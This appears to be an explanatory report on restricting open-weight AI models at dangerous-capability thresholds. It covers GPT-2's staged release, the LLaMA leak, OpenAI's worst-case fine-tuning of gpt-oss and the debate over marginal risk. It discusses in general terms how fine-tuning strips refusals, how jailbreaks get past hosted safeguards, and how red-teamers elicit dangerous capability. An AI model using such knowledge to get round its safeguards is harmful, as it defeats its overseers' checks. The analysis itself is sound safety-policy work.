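# Restricting open-weight AI models at dangerous-capability thresholds: what staged and gated releases show

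## Open weights, capability thresholds and staged release

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is stored as a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers produce the weights through training, a long computation that repeatedly adjusts them until the model does well on its training material. Training is expensive, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of Meta's Llama 2 models at 3.3 million hours on data-centre chips, or about $6 million at the cloud prices of the time.

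Developers offer models to the public in two main ways. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, modify and run. Many people call such models "open source", but most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and much of the code. Outsiders can therefore alter the model but not rebuild it from scratch.

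Since 2019, several developers have judged a model too dangerous to release to everyone at once, and have withheld it or limited access to it. The best-known recent cases involve hosted models, but governments and companies must also decide what to do about downloadable ones. If developers held back a hosted model at some level of capability, does it follow that nobody should publish the weights of a model at that level?

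### What a host can do and a publisher cannot

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can intervene when a question arrives or before the answer is sent back. The provider loses this control when users download a model, because they can run it entirely on their own computers.

A host can therefore refuse a request. Developers train models to decline certain tasks, and hosts add classifiers, separate programs that block prompts and replies that break the rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on preparations for GPT-6 Astra, gives the model a refusal rate of 91.5% on prompts designed to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set stricter limits for accounts it rated as higher risk. Of these safeguards, published weights contain only the trained refusals, and users can remove those by fine-tuning, which means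 training the model a little further on new data. A small number of harmful examples can be enough, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI. A publisher can bundle a classifier with the weights, but whoever runs the model can switch it off.

Refusal alone is imprecise, because many dangerous requests look like ordinary ones. Someone who asks a model to find flaws in software may want to repair them or to break in, and Kapoor and colleagues note that a host struggles to tell which. So hosts also monitor use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (2026) describes plans from October 2024 for real-time classifiers, slower and more thorough checks afterwards, and a procedure for handling new jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. A developer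 that publishes weights sees none of this traffic by default, because users may run the model on their own machines, on rented servers, or through a company that specialises in hosting open models. Such a company knows which model it is serving, and the developer can ask it for help.

Hosted models are also easier to repair. When somebody finds a jailbreak in one, the host can retrain its classifiers or change the model's standing instructions, and the correction reaches every user at once. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a corrected version too, but the old one stays on people's disks, and an attacker has no reason to switch. Tse and colleagues note that a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

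Finally, a host can withdraw the model from one customer or from everyone. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". The publisher can ask download sites to remove the files, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. Publishing too early is therefore harder to correct than waiting too long, because a company that has kept a model on its servers can still publish the weights later.

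Some people want open weights for these reasons. Hosts regularly retire old models, so researchers cannot repeat earlier experiments, and a hospital may need a model that never sends patient records to anyone else. But this privacy also hides what attackers do with a model.

The host's control is also incomplete. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune their models, which can weaken the safeguards on closed models too. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a closed release is inherently safe. The host still has more control than a publisher of open weights, who has hardly any, and how much that difference matters depends on what the model can do.

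### Capability thresholds and how developers test for them

A dangerous-capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which extra safeguards or limits on release apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such thresholds, High and Critical, for abilities that could contribute to severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

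In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws and build working attacks on them ("zero-day exploits") across many well-defended real systems, without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only the goal.

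A model can still be released after crossing a capability threshold. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model; at Critical, it requires them during development as well. The safeguards it lists against malicious users are monitoring use, limiting access to trusted people, and training the model to refuse harmful requests despite jailbreaks. Monitoring is only possible if someone hosts the model, trusted access is only possible if someone controls who can use it, and determined fine-tuning removes refusals. A company can therefore find a hosted model acceptable at a capability level where the same safeguards would do little to reduce the risk from published weights.

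Testing begins with automated evaluations, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a capability threshold. If the results are inconclusive, OpenAI can order "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations. Testers use the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a capable attacker would look for both. If the company plans to publish the weights, it should also fine-tune the model. OpenAI treats even these results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since people keep finding ways to improve a finished model's performance. An internal safety group then weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders.

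On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

The evidence for calling Astra Critical was strong but uneven, so the decision took judgement as well as measurement. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the score may be inflated because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training; in one task it failed with the flaw it was given but succeeded with another that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra again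 did far better than its predecessor. Astra also produced working attacks on a browser and an operating system, both widely used and well defended, while company experts supervised without offering ideas. The outside firm Irregular saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but observed no success against fully hardened targets.

Setting a threshold also takes judgement. For some of its newer biology tests, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help choose the indicative score, and described the choice as difficult. Anthropic's page lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, the last of which revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Because companies write these rules for themselves, a precedent set at one company's "Critical" level does not translate directly into another's terms. Özcan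 and colleagues observe that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open.

Tse and colleagues argue that thresholds for open weights may need to be lower than for hosted models. A publisher has to judge the model by what a skilled and well-funded team could get out of it after fine-tuning, and a single release exposes it to every kind of user at once. They add that open weights also help defenders, so a society with better defences could tolerate a more capable release. The argument is somewhat more credible because a developer of open-weight models endorsed it, though the framework sets no numerical threshold.

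### Three ways of holding back

Words such as "phased", "limited" and "staged" can refer to three practices that leave the developer with very different amounts of control.

In a staged release of weights, the developer publishes downloadable versions of a model in steps, usually smaller ones first, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. The developer can watch how people use the small version before deciding whether to release the large one, but it cannot recall the small version even if people use it harmfully.

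Gated access to a hosted model lets only approved users send it requests, without giving them the weights. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra started this way. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that organisations in the company's Daybreak Access programme would get it first, with paying subscribers and developers following within days. Only a smaller group got its most advanced cyber functions, and OpenAI can widen, shrink or close that group.

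A developer can also gate the weights themselves, sending the files only to approved applicants. As with gated access to a hosted model, people apply and somebody vets them. But once the developer sends out the first file, the restriction holds only as long as every recipient keeps their copy private. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA 1, from March 2023, to show how hard such restrictions are to enforce.

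Developers can combine these methods. By its own account, in the framework it co-wrote, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in three stages in August 2026. It first had vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through a programming interface, and released the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI could still have stopped the release during the hosted stages.

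### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues propose measuring the marginal risk of releasing an open model, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. In their example, a downloadable model can explain how a certain disease spreads, but Wikipedia explains it just as well, so publishing the weights adds no danger in that respect. To assess marginal risk, they name the threat, establish the existing risk and defences, and then ask what the open model changes, how easily defenders could respond, and which assumptions the answer depends on.

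"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", published in February 2024, found that the added risk from open models depends on the type of misuse. The added risk was considerable for open image models that users had fine-tuned to make sexual pictures of particular people, because these models made the task far easier for amateurs than photo-editing software had. The paper judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws. That judgement came long before a model could break into a hardened browser by itself, and it does not carry over to a model of Astra's ability. The paper said the risk would change with capabilities and defences. It also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

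How much a new model adds depends on the baseline. It may add a lot compared with the tools of 2021, the baseline in OpenAI's biological threshold, but almost nothing compared with an open-weight model from last month. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound over successive releases even when each looks acceptable alone, and a developer who always compares its model with the latest rival will never measure the total increase. OpenAI's framework has a clause on this problem. If another developer releases a system at High or Critical without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the rival.

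Marginal risk is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It leaves out the benefits of publishing and the drawbacks of not publishing.

### Why the answer is not automatic

At first sight, a company's decision to restrict a hosted model seems to be a decisive argument for restricting open weights. If the company could refuse requests, monitor use, fix the model and withdraw it, but still thought it too risky to offer widely, a publisher of open weights should be even more careful because it can't reliably do any of those things.

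The argument has force, but it assumes that the two decisions concern the same risk at the same time. A host can restrict access on limited evidence because it can lift the restriction a week later. OpenAI began its precautions over Astra when it knew only that it could not rule out the Critical level. By the time a developer is ready to publish the weights of an equally capable model, other models may already offer the same capability, or defenders may have fixed the vulnerabilities that made it dangerous. Either change would lower the marginal risk, but the developer would have to show that it had happened.

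Some open-weight models fit on a personal device, while others need specialised equipment, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, an essay against banning open-weight models. The largest need accelerators, the costly chips that data centres use to train and run AI, so most people can't afford to run them even when they are free to download. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the added misuse risk from the most capable open-weight models.

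That barrier is weaker than it looks, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else. People who download it still need chips to run it, but they can rent them. Companies that rent out chips or host open models can refuse customers.

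## GPT-2 and LLaMA: the first staged and gated weights

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 and declined to publish it. The company had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and it could continue almost any opening with several coherent paragraphs. It was weak by later standards. It sometimes described fires burning under water, and even on familiar subjects only about half of its attempts were reasonable. But OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such a system to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

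OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), together with the training data and training code. It published a technical paper and a version about a twelfth of the size. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some researchers could reproduce the model, but thought withholding the weights would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do.

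Many researchers disliked the decision. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of the teaching group fast.ai made a case for releasing the model in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), though he did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released it.

The February announcement contained no schedule. OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published a second, larger version.

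| Stage (2019) | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August 20 | 774 million | 50% |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | 100% |

OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the three smaller GPT-2 models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) counts 264 days from GPT-2's announcement to the release of its largest weights, compared with eleven days for Kimi K3, a 2026 Chinese model.

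OpenAI gave two main reasons for releasing the 355-million-parameter version in May. It was worse than the full model at producing coherent text, and many others could already train a model as good as that version. OpenAI also considered demand for the model, signs of misuse, and how soon others were likely to publish their own. It said it was uncertain about some of these factors and did not say how much weight each one carried.

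### What OpenAI learned between the stages

While the public had the small versions, OpenAI shared the large ones with outside researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), which OpenAI published in August and revised in November, describes the arrangement and its results. Some partners received the weights under a legal agreement. Others used a "secure sampling interface", which let them generate text without having the weights. By August there were four partners, all universities or university institutes. Two worked on bias and on detecting the output of fine-tuned models, and the other two, Cornell and Middlebury, studied how the model might do harm.

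OpenAI's *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019) reports a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples by hand, as a propagandist would, so the result reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. Cornell later asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2 on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

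A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. The models could write propaganda for each. This showed that misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group had tried it or would have gained much from it.

OpenAI also built a detector, which recognised about 95% of the full model's text. The company judged this too low for the detector to work alone, and had estimated in August that a practical system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. Accuracy must be this high because most writing is human. Suppose one post in a hundred on a website is machine-written, and the detector judges 95% of both kinds correctly. Among 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 written by people, so about five in six flagged posts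 would be human. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag about ten posts. Fine-tuning the language model made detection even harder.

OpenAI's *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019) reported that by November the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases of either. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

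### Replication with borrowed chips

OpenAI's delay could last only until someone else published an equivalent model. Several developers cooperated by withholding their own large models. For example, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the largest versions of Grover, a system for writing and detecting fake news. But OpenAI could not require others to do the same, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

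The first well-known attempt to replicate GPT-2 came from Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he describes about 200 hours of work, mostly in April and May 2019, on chips that Google lent him for free through a programme for researchers. He also spent €600 to €800 of his own money on cloud services. He had never worked with this kind of model or these chips before, and he notes that Google asked for no formal qualifications. He planned to publish the weights on July 1 unless someone persuaded him not to.

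Leahy's model was much weaker than OpenAI's. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 had an error score of 8.63 and Leahy's model 109.47 (lower is better). In *Addendum* he attributed the gap to differences in the training set-up, since he had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. He decided against publishing the model, partly because someone better equipped might use it as a shortcut.

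Two master's students at Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model between OpenAI's August and November stages. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report scores similar to the original's on most tests. The students had no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted the published code for Grover and collected training text by following OpenAI's description of its method, which was to take web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Google donated the computing, which the students valued at about $50,000 in cloud prices. They argued that so many people could do the same that withholding the model gave little protection, and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text.

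OpenAI's paper had already described most of the method, and the training text was on the open web. The remaining obstacle was computing power, which a would-be propagandist could rent. When computing power can be rented, withholding weights delays a funded imitator by the time it takes to get the training right. Leahy's failure shows that this could take a while, even with ample hardware. The Brown students needed at least about six months from OpenAI's announcement, and after that anyone could download a close substitute. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, concludes that a skilled attacker with enough computing power could have copied GPT-2 before defenders were ready. That inference is reasonable, though nobody has shown that an attacker did it.

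Training a model as good as GPT-2 has since become much cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who put the original training cost at $43,000 and could beat GPT-2's score in January 2026 for about $73, in three hours on a single machine with eight chips. Withholding a model of a given ability therefore delays others less each year. This doesn't apply to a model that is far ahead of everyone else's when it appears. Training Llama 2 in 2023 cost about 120 times what the Brown students estimated, and few outsiders could have borrowed that much computing from a research programme.

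The replications also showed how much OpenAI depended on other people's restraint. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community and concludes that the existing scientific field offers "an insecure footing" for rules of this kind. Researchers expect one another to publish their models for others to check and build on. By November, others had released models larger than GPT-2, but OpenAI still went ahead with its last stage to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

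### LLaMA leaks within about a week

Four years later, in February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It gated the weights, approving researchers case by case. Approved researchers outside Meta could then study the models' biases and errors on their own computers. Meta did not plan to give the general public the weights or a chatbot.

The restriction lasted about a week. On Friday, March 3, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, CyberScoop reported, and copies spread through BitTorrent, a system in which users share pieces of files directly with one another, without a central server. Someone proposed adding the link to Meta's own page on the code-sharing site GitHub. By Saturday, a user had the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, running in about 22 gigabytes of chip memory, according to gHacks' *Brace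 for impact* (2023). The user didn't need to train a model, as the Brown students had, because Meta had already paid for the training.

Meta said it would not give up its open research practice (Fortune, 2023). It later dropped the waiting period. Commey reports that Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 on the day it announced the model.

In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They called the leak predictable and complained that LLaMA would write a message from a fake son begging for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering the model through an API or a restricted environment on its own machines. They also accepted that full access allows research that is harder to do on a closed system.

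Their evidence of actual misuse was thin. They mentioned people who used LLaMA to automate Tinder conversations, and a LLaMA-based Stanford chatbot that its makers took down after it gave wrong and troubling answers. For spam and cybercrime, they wrote that it was "easy to imagine" criminals adopting the model.

### Rationing copies and rationing access to a server

Meta could not revoke a leaked file the way a host can revoke a leaked password, so its restriction depended on every approved researcher keeping the weights private. As an illustration, if each recipient had an independent 1% chance of passing the file on, the probability that it stayed secret would be about 37% with 100 recipients and less than 1% with 500. Real recipients are not equally careless, but the calculation shows why a restriction can fail when the list is long, even if each applicant is carefully vetted. A longer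 list also means more abuse on a server, but there each case stays separate and the host can deal with it.

Weights may be less likely to leak when only a few partners have access to them. OpenAI began sharing the full GPT-2 with partners in May 2019, and three months later no model of that size was public. It had only a handful of partner institutions, some of which had signed an agreement and some of which never received the file. The partners could also expect the weights to be public within months, so they had little reason to leak them. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that it had to weigh bringing in more partners against the risk of a leak. Meta gave LLaMA to a wider and looser group, although its approach may have failed because of a single recipient whom stricter vetting would have missed.

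Hosting a model on a server protects its weights only if no copy leaks. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A company that hosts a model before publishing its weights therefore has to secure them in the meantime to keep the option of not publishing.

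### What the absence of a disaster can prove

No disaster followed the release of GPT-2, but that by itself doesn't show whether OpenAI's caution was needless or whether staged release works. Some people conclude that the caution was needless, because anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019. Others conclude from the same outcome that staged release works, because OpenAI released the model in stages.

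The lack of visible harm since 2019 is some evidence that withholding GPT-2 was needless. A wave of GPT-2 propaganda big enough to disrupt public life would probably have attracted attention, so the model was probably not very dangerous. Smaller harms could have gone unnoticed, because generated text carries no label and OpenAI's own detector could not reliably pick it out. The good outcome is also weak evidence of how large the risk was, or looked, in February 2019. Suppose one person had put the chance of serious harm at 10% and another at zero. The first expected a harmless outcome nine times in ten, so one harmless release favours the second person's view only by a ratio of 10 to 9. It would take many similar releases to settle their disagreement.

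Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Jack Clark, who helped write the 2019 announcement, as saying that people who forecast AI risks may be right about what will happen but have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. Clark sees this as a reason for caution about policies based on imagined risks. He still supports the 2019 recommendation that governments monitor the spread and progress of AI, which would give them better evidence than forecasts.

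The opposite lesson, that staging worked, has stronger support as a claim about producing knowledge than as one about preventing harm. OpenAI's partners studied a model that the public did not yet have, and MIT Technology Review reported that the company considered both the stages and the partnerships worth repeating. Showing that the stages prevented harm would require evidence that publishing everything in February would have caused more of it. That evidence would have to come from a comparable model released all at once and monitored equally closely for misuse. The closest is OpenGPT-2, which the Brown students published without stages. But it appeared at most eleven weeks before OpenAI's full model, when three smaller versions were already in circulation, so it can't show what an immediate release would have done.

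OpenAI also did not say beforehand what result would make it stop. In August it wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change its plans, but not how bad either would have to be. It said the credibility results available then made it more cautious. In November it said Cornell's later scores made it more inclined to publish, because the full model scored only 0.19 points above the 774-million version already out. The gain over the 355-million version published in May was 0.84. Each release raised the baseline for judging the next, and OpenAI had set no limit on the total increase. Its report conceded that researchers could not yet compare how easily people could misuse different models, and without a way to do that the company could hardly have set a meaningful limit. Four years later, the two senators asked Meta whether it had any policy for withholding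 a model from the public once it became capable enough at particular tasks.

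## gpt-oss: testing a model against a threshold before publishing its weights

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had released GPT-2 in 2019 in increasingly large versions, without saying what result would make it stop. By 2025 its *Preparedness Framework* set a written limit, the High threshold. Before publishing the gpt-oss weights, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could get the model to exceed that threshold.

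*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests, but refusal rates are a poor guide to the danger of a downloadable model because users can retrain it. The OpenAI team therefore retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and measured how capable it became. The team called this "malicious fine-tuning"; a more general name is worst-case fine-tuning. OpenAI did not release the retrained versions.

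### The simulated attacker

A worst-case estimate depends on what kind of attacker it assumes. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) says developers often leave this vague, which makes their results hard to interpret and compare. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, including technical skill, knowledge of the field, money and time.

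Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised training data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. An attacker who could would gain little from the release. OpenAI simulated this attacker with the training system it uses for its own reasoning models, so the test represented a well-funded professional team rather than a hobbyist.

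The release included two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and the team worked with the larger one. For biology, the team trained the model to use a web browser while answering biology and chemistry questions. They added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols because early versions lagged furthest behind human experts at this task. They also made a version that almost never refused requests and still did well on general tests.

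For cybersecurity, the team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a web browser and a command line with security tools, and the team blocked sites that contained the solutions. The team left out self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's framework, because gpt-oss was far from the threshold there and a little fine-tuning was unlikely to close the gap.

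The main closed model for comparison was OpenAI's o3. In biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the hosted version. The open-weight models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. OpenAI did not retrain them, but it included Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek's model, to estimate how much a browser would help.

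### What the retrained model could do

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge (multiple choice) | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Lower | Level, within the margin of error |
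| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek with a browser |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks | Both zero without hints | Not compared |

On the long-answer test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer, while the retrained version beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. Refusals are therefore a poor measure of what a model can do. The retrained version fell short of the experts' 54% baseline for finding errors in protocols, despite the extra exercises. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run the four outside tests, but finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out.

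Most of the improvement in biology came from giving the model a browser and retraining it to stop refusing. Neither helped in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused those tasks, and the retrained one did not try to browse in 74% of cases. The retrained model's score on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. It misjudged how long commands would take, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches. These weaknesses affect any long task, and training on hacking did little to reduce them.

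Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker using a private computer to search public code for flaws might accept that many attempts, but one attacking a live network probably could not, because hundreds of failures would attract attention.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High threshold in either area. The findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights, though OpenAI's framework also calls for judgement about threats and safeguards.

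The model fell further short of the High threshold in cybersecurity than in biology. It could not get through an easy simulated network, so it was a long way from automating attacks on real ones. In biology, the retrained model performed about as well as o3 on the outside tests, and OpenAI had placed o3 below High. But less than three weeks before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI had begun treating its hosted product ChatGPT agent as High in biology. The gap between o3's level and High was therefore perhaps no more than one product generation.

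Wallace and colleagues say the test could also have underestimated what a real attacker would achieve, because their training data was small and included no real zero-day flaws, their tools were simple, and they did not try adding back the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of their biology tests measured harmless skills that a weapon-maker would need, rather than weapon-making itself. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That is a reason to leave a margin below the threshold, but OpenAI named no margin for gpt-oss.

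### Absolute capability and marginal risk

OpenAI judged gpt-oss by two standards, absolute capability and marginal risk. Absolute capability covers the most dangerous things the model can do, regardless of what else is available. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is close to this standard because it compares the model with the tools of 2021, a baseline that later releases don't change. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds beyond that of current models and tools. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases.

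The two standards can conflict. A model may be more capable than every open rival and still be harmless, or it may be dangerous but add nothing new because its rivals are already as dangerous. Both standards favoured publishing gpt-oss, though the marginal one did so less clearly. In biology, the retrained model was generally the strongest open-weight model tested, and the team accepted that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new capability.

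The scores probably overstate how much gpt-oss added, because the rival models had not been retrained in the same way. In a fairer comparison, the team tested the released gpt-oss without a browser and found that some existing open model already scored about as well on most biology tests.

The result also depends on which models count as existing alternatives. If hosted models count, a developer can call almost any open release harmless, because a stronger hosted model usually exists. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 was a sensible way to judge whether gpt-oss reached the High threshold, because if o3 falls below it, a weaker model should too. It is weaker evidence that attackers already had the same ability. They would have had to get past o3's refusals repeatedly while OpenAI could monitor them and close their accounts, so o3 was not an adequate substitute for a model they could run in private.

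### The ratchet objection

If developers compare each new model with the best open-weight model already available, each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule lets a developer publish any model that scores no more than three points above the current best on a test of dangerous biology capabilities. Ten releases could each follow the rule and together raise the best score by thirty points, even if every developer acted in good faith.

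Measurement error makes the drift harder to notice. On some of OpenAI's tests the margin of error was several points wide, so a real increase could look like no difference. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of releases could bring open models to High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements".

Their answer was to consider absolute risk as well. A fixed limit stops the ratchet if developers keep to it. But OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases lets the company relax its safeguards when doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. That condition is itself a marginal test, so the exception could restart the ratchet.

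Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the baseline rises because the world has changed. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one won't stop him, and it will deprive everybody else. This argument holds for models that are truly equivalent, but it doesn't justify the three extra points. Equal test scores also don't prove that two models are equivalent, because one may be cheaper to run, easier to retrain or less prone to making things up. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scores leave out such differences.

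The ratchet would also matter less if defences improved as fast as the models. Tse and colleagues suggest that what user communities learn about threats might allow higher thresholds over time. Zuckerberg goes further in *The Future is for Everyone*, calling a balance of power "the foundation of safety", with powerful AI held by many rather than a few.

In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic disputes the assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Its main example is biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to organise. If so, waiting a few months between releases would help much less in biology than in cybersecurity, where a software maker can sometimes fix a flaw within days. Anthropic opposes a ban on open-weight models and asks for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or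 closed.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend and ask whether the threshold for release should move. A developer could do this with little extra work by comparing each new model with last month's best open model, to see what the release adds, and with the best open model from a fixed date, to see how much the whole series of releases has added.

### Meta's framework and its releases

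Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophes that are "net new", meaning that people could not cause them using existing tools without general-purpose AI. Because this baseline excludes general-purpose AI, another company's open model cannot raise it and make Meta's model look harmless. Meta does examine comparable models and report their results, but as context.

Under this framework a model is High if deploying it could contribute substantially to one of the listed routes to catastrophe. One such route is finding and exploiting serious flaws in popular software that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. Meta will then deploy the model only with safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". It applies the same rule to open and closed releases, but in practice the rule is much stricter for open ones, because the safeguards on a downloadable model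 would have to keep working after strangers had altered it.

In the current version of its framework, Meta also promises to publish a report for every frontier release, open or closed, and an update when it releases the weights of a model it had kept closed. The version in place in July 2025 did not commit Meta to publishing its assessments, and Özcan and colleagues observed that month that Meta had released the weights of its most advanced models without a public assessment against the framework.

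The release of Muse Spark Open on October 15, 2026 shows how much the timing of such a report matters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two high-end desktop computers. Meta wrote that the model had received extra safety training and met the release thresholds in the company's framework. It published detailed results in a model card and promised the full evaluation report "soon", so people could download the weights before outsiders could read the full case for publishing them. Critics who find a mistake in a late report can still get the release of a hosted model reversed, but they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

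In the announcement, Meta also emphasises the strength of the model's safeguards but doesn't say whether it retrained the model to see what it could do without them. For a downloadable model, what it can do without safeguards matters more than how strong they are, as OpenAI's zero on the long-answer test shows.

Meta appears to keep its open releases somewhat behind its best models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company planned to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by early September Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it ranked the model below Muse Wonder, which it had released earlier that week (AiSeek, *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open*, 2026). A company that releases a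 hosted model first can learn from its misuse before publishing the weights of a similar one.

### Scrutiny by distance from the frontier

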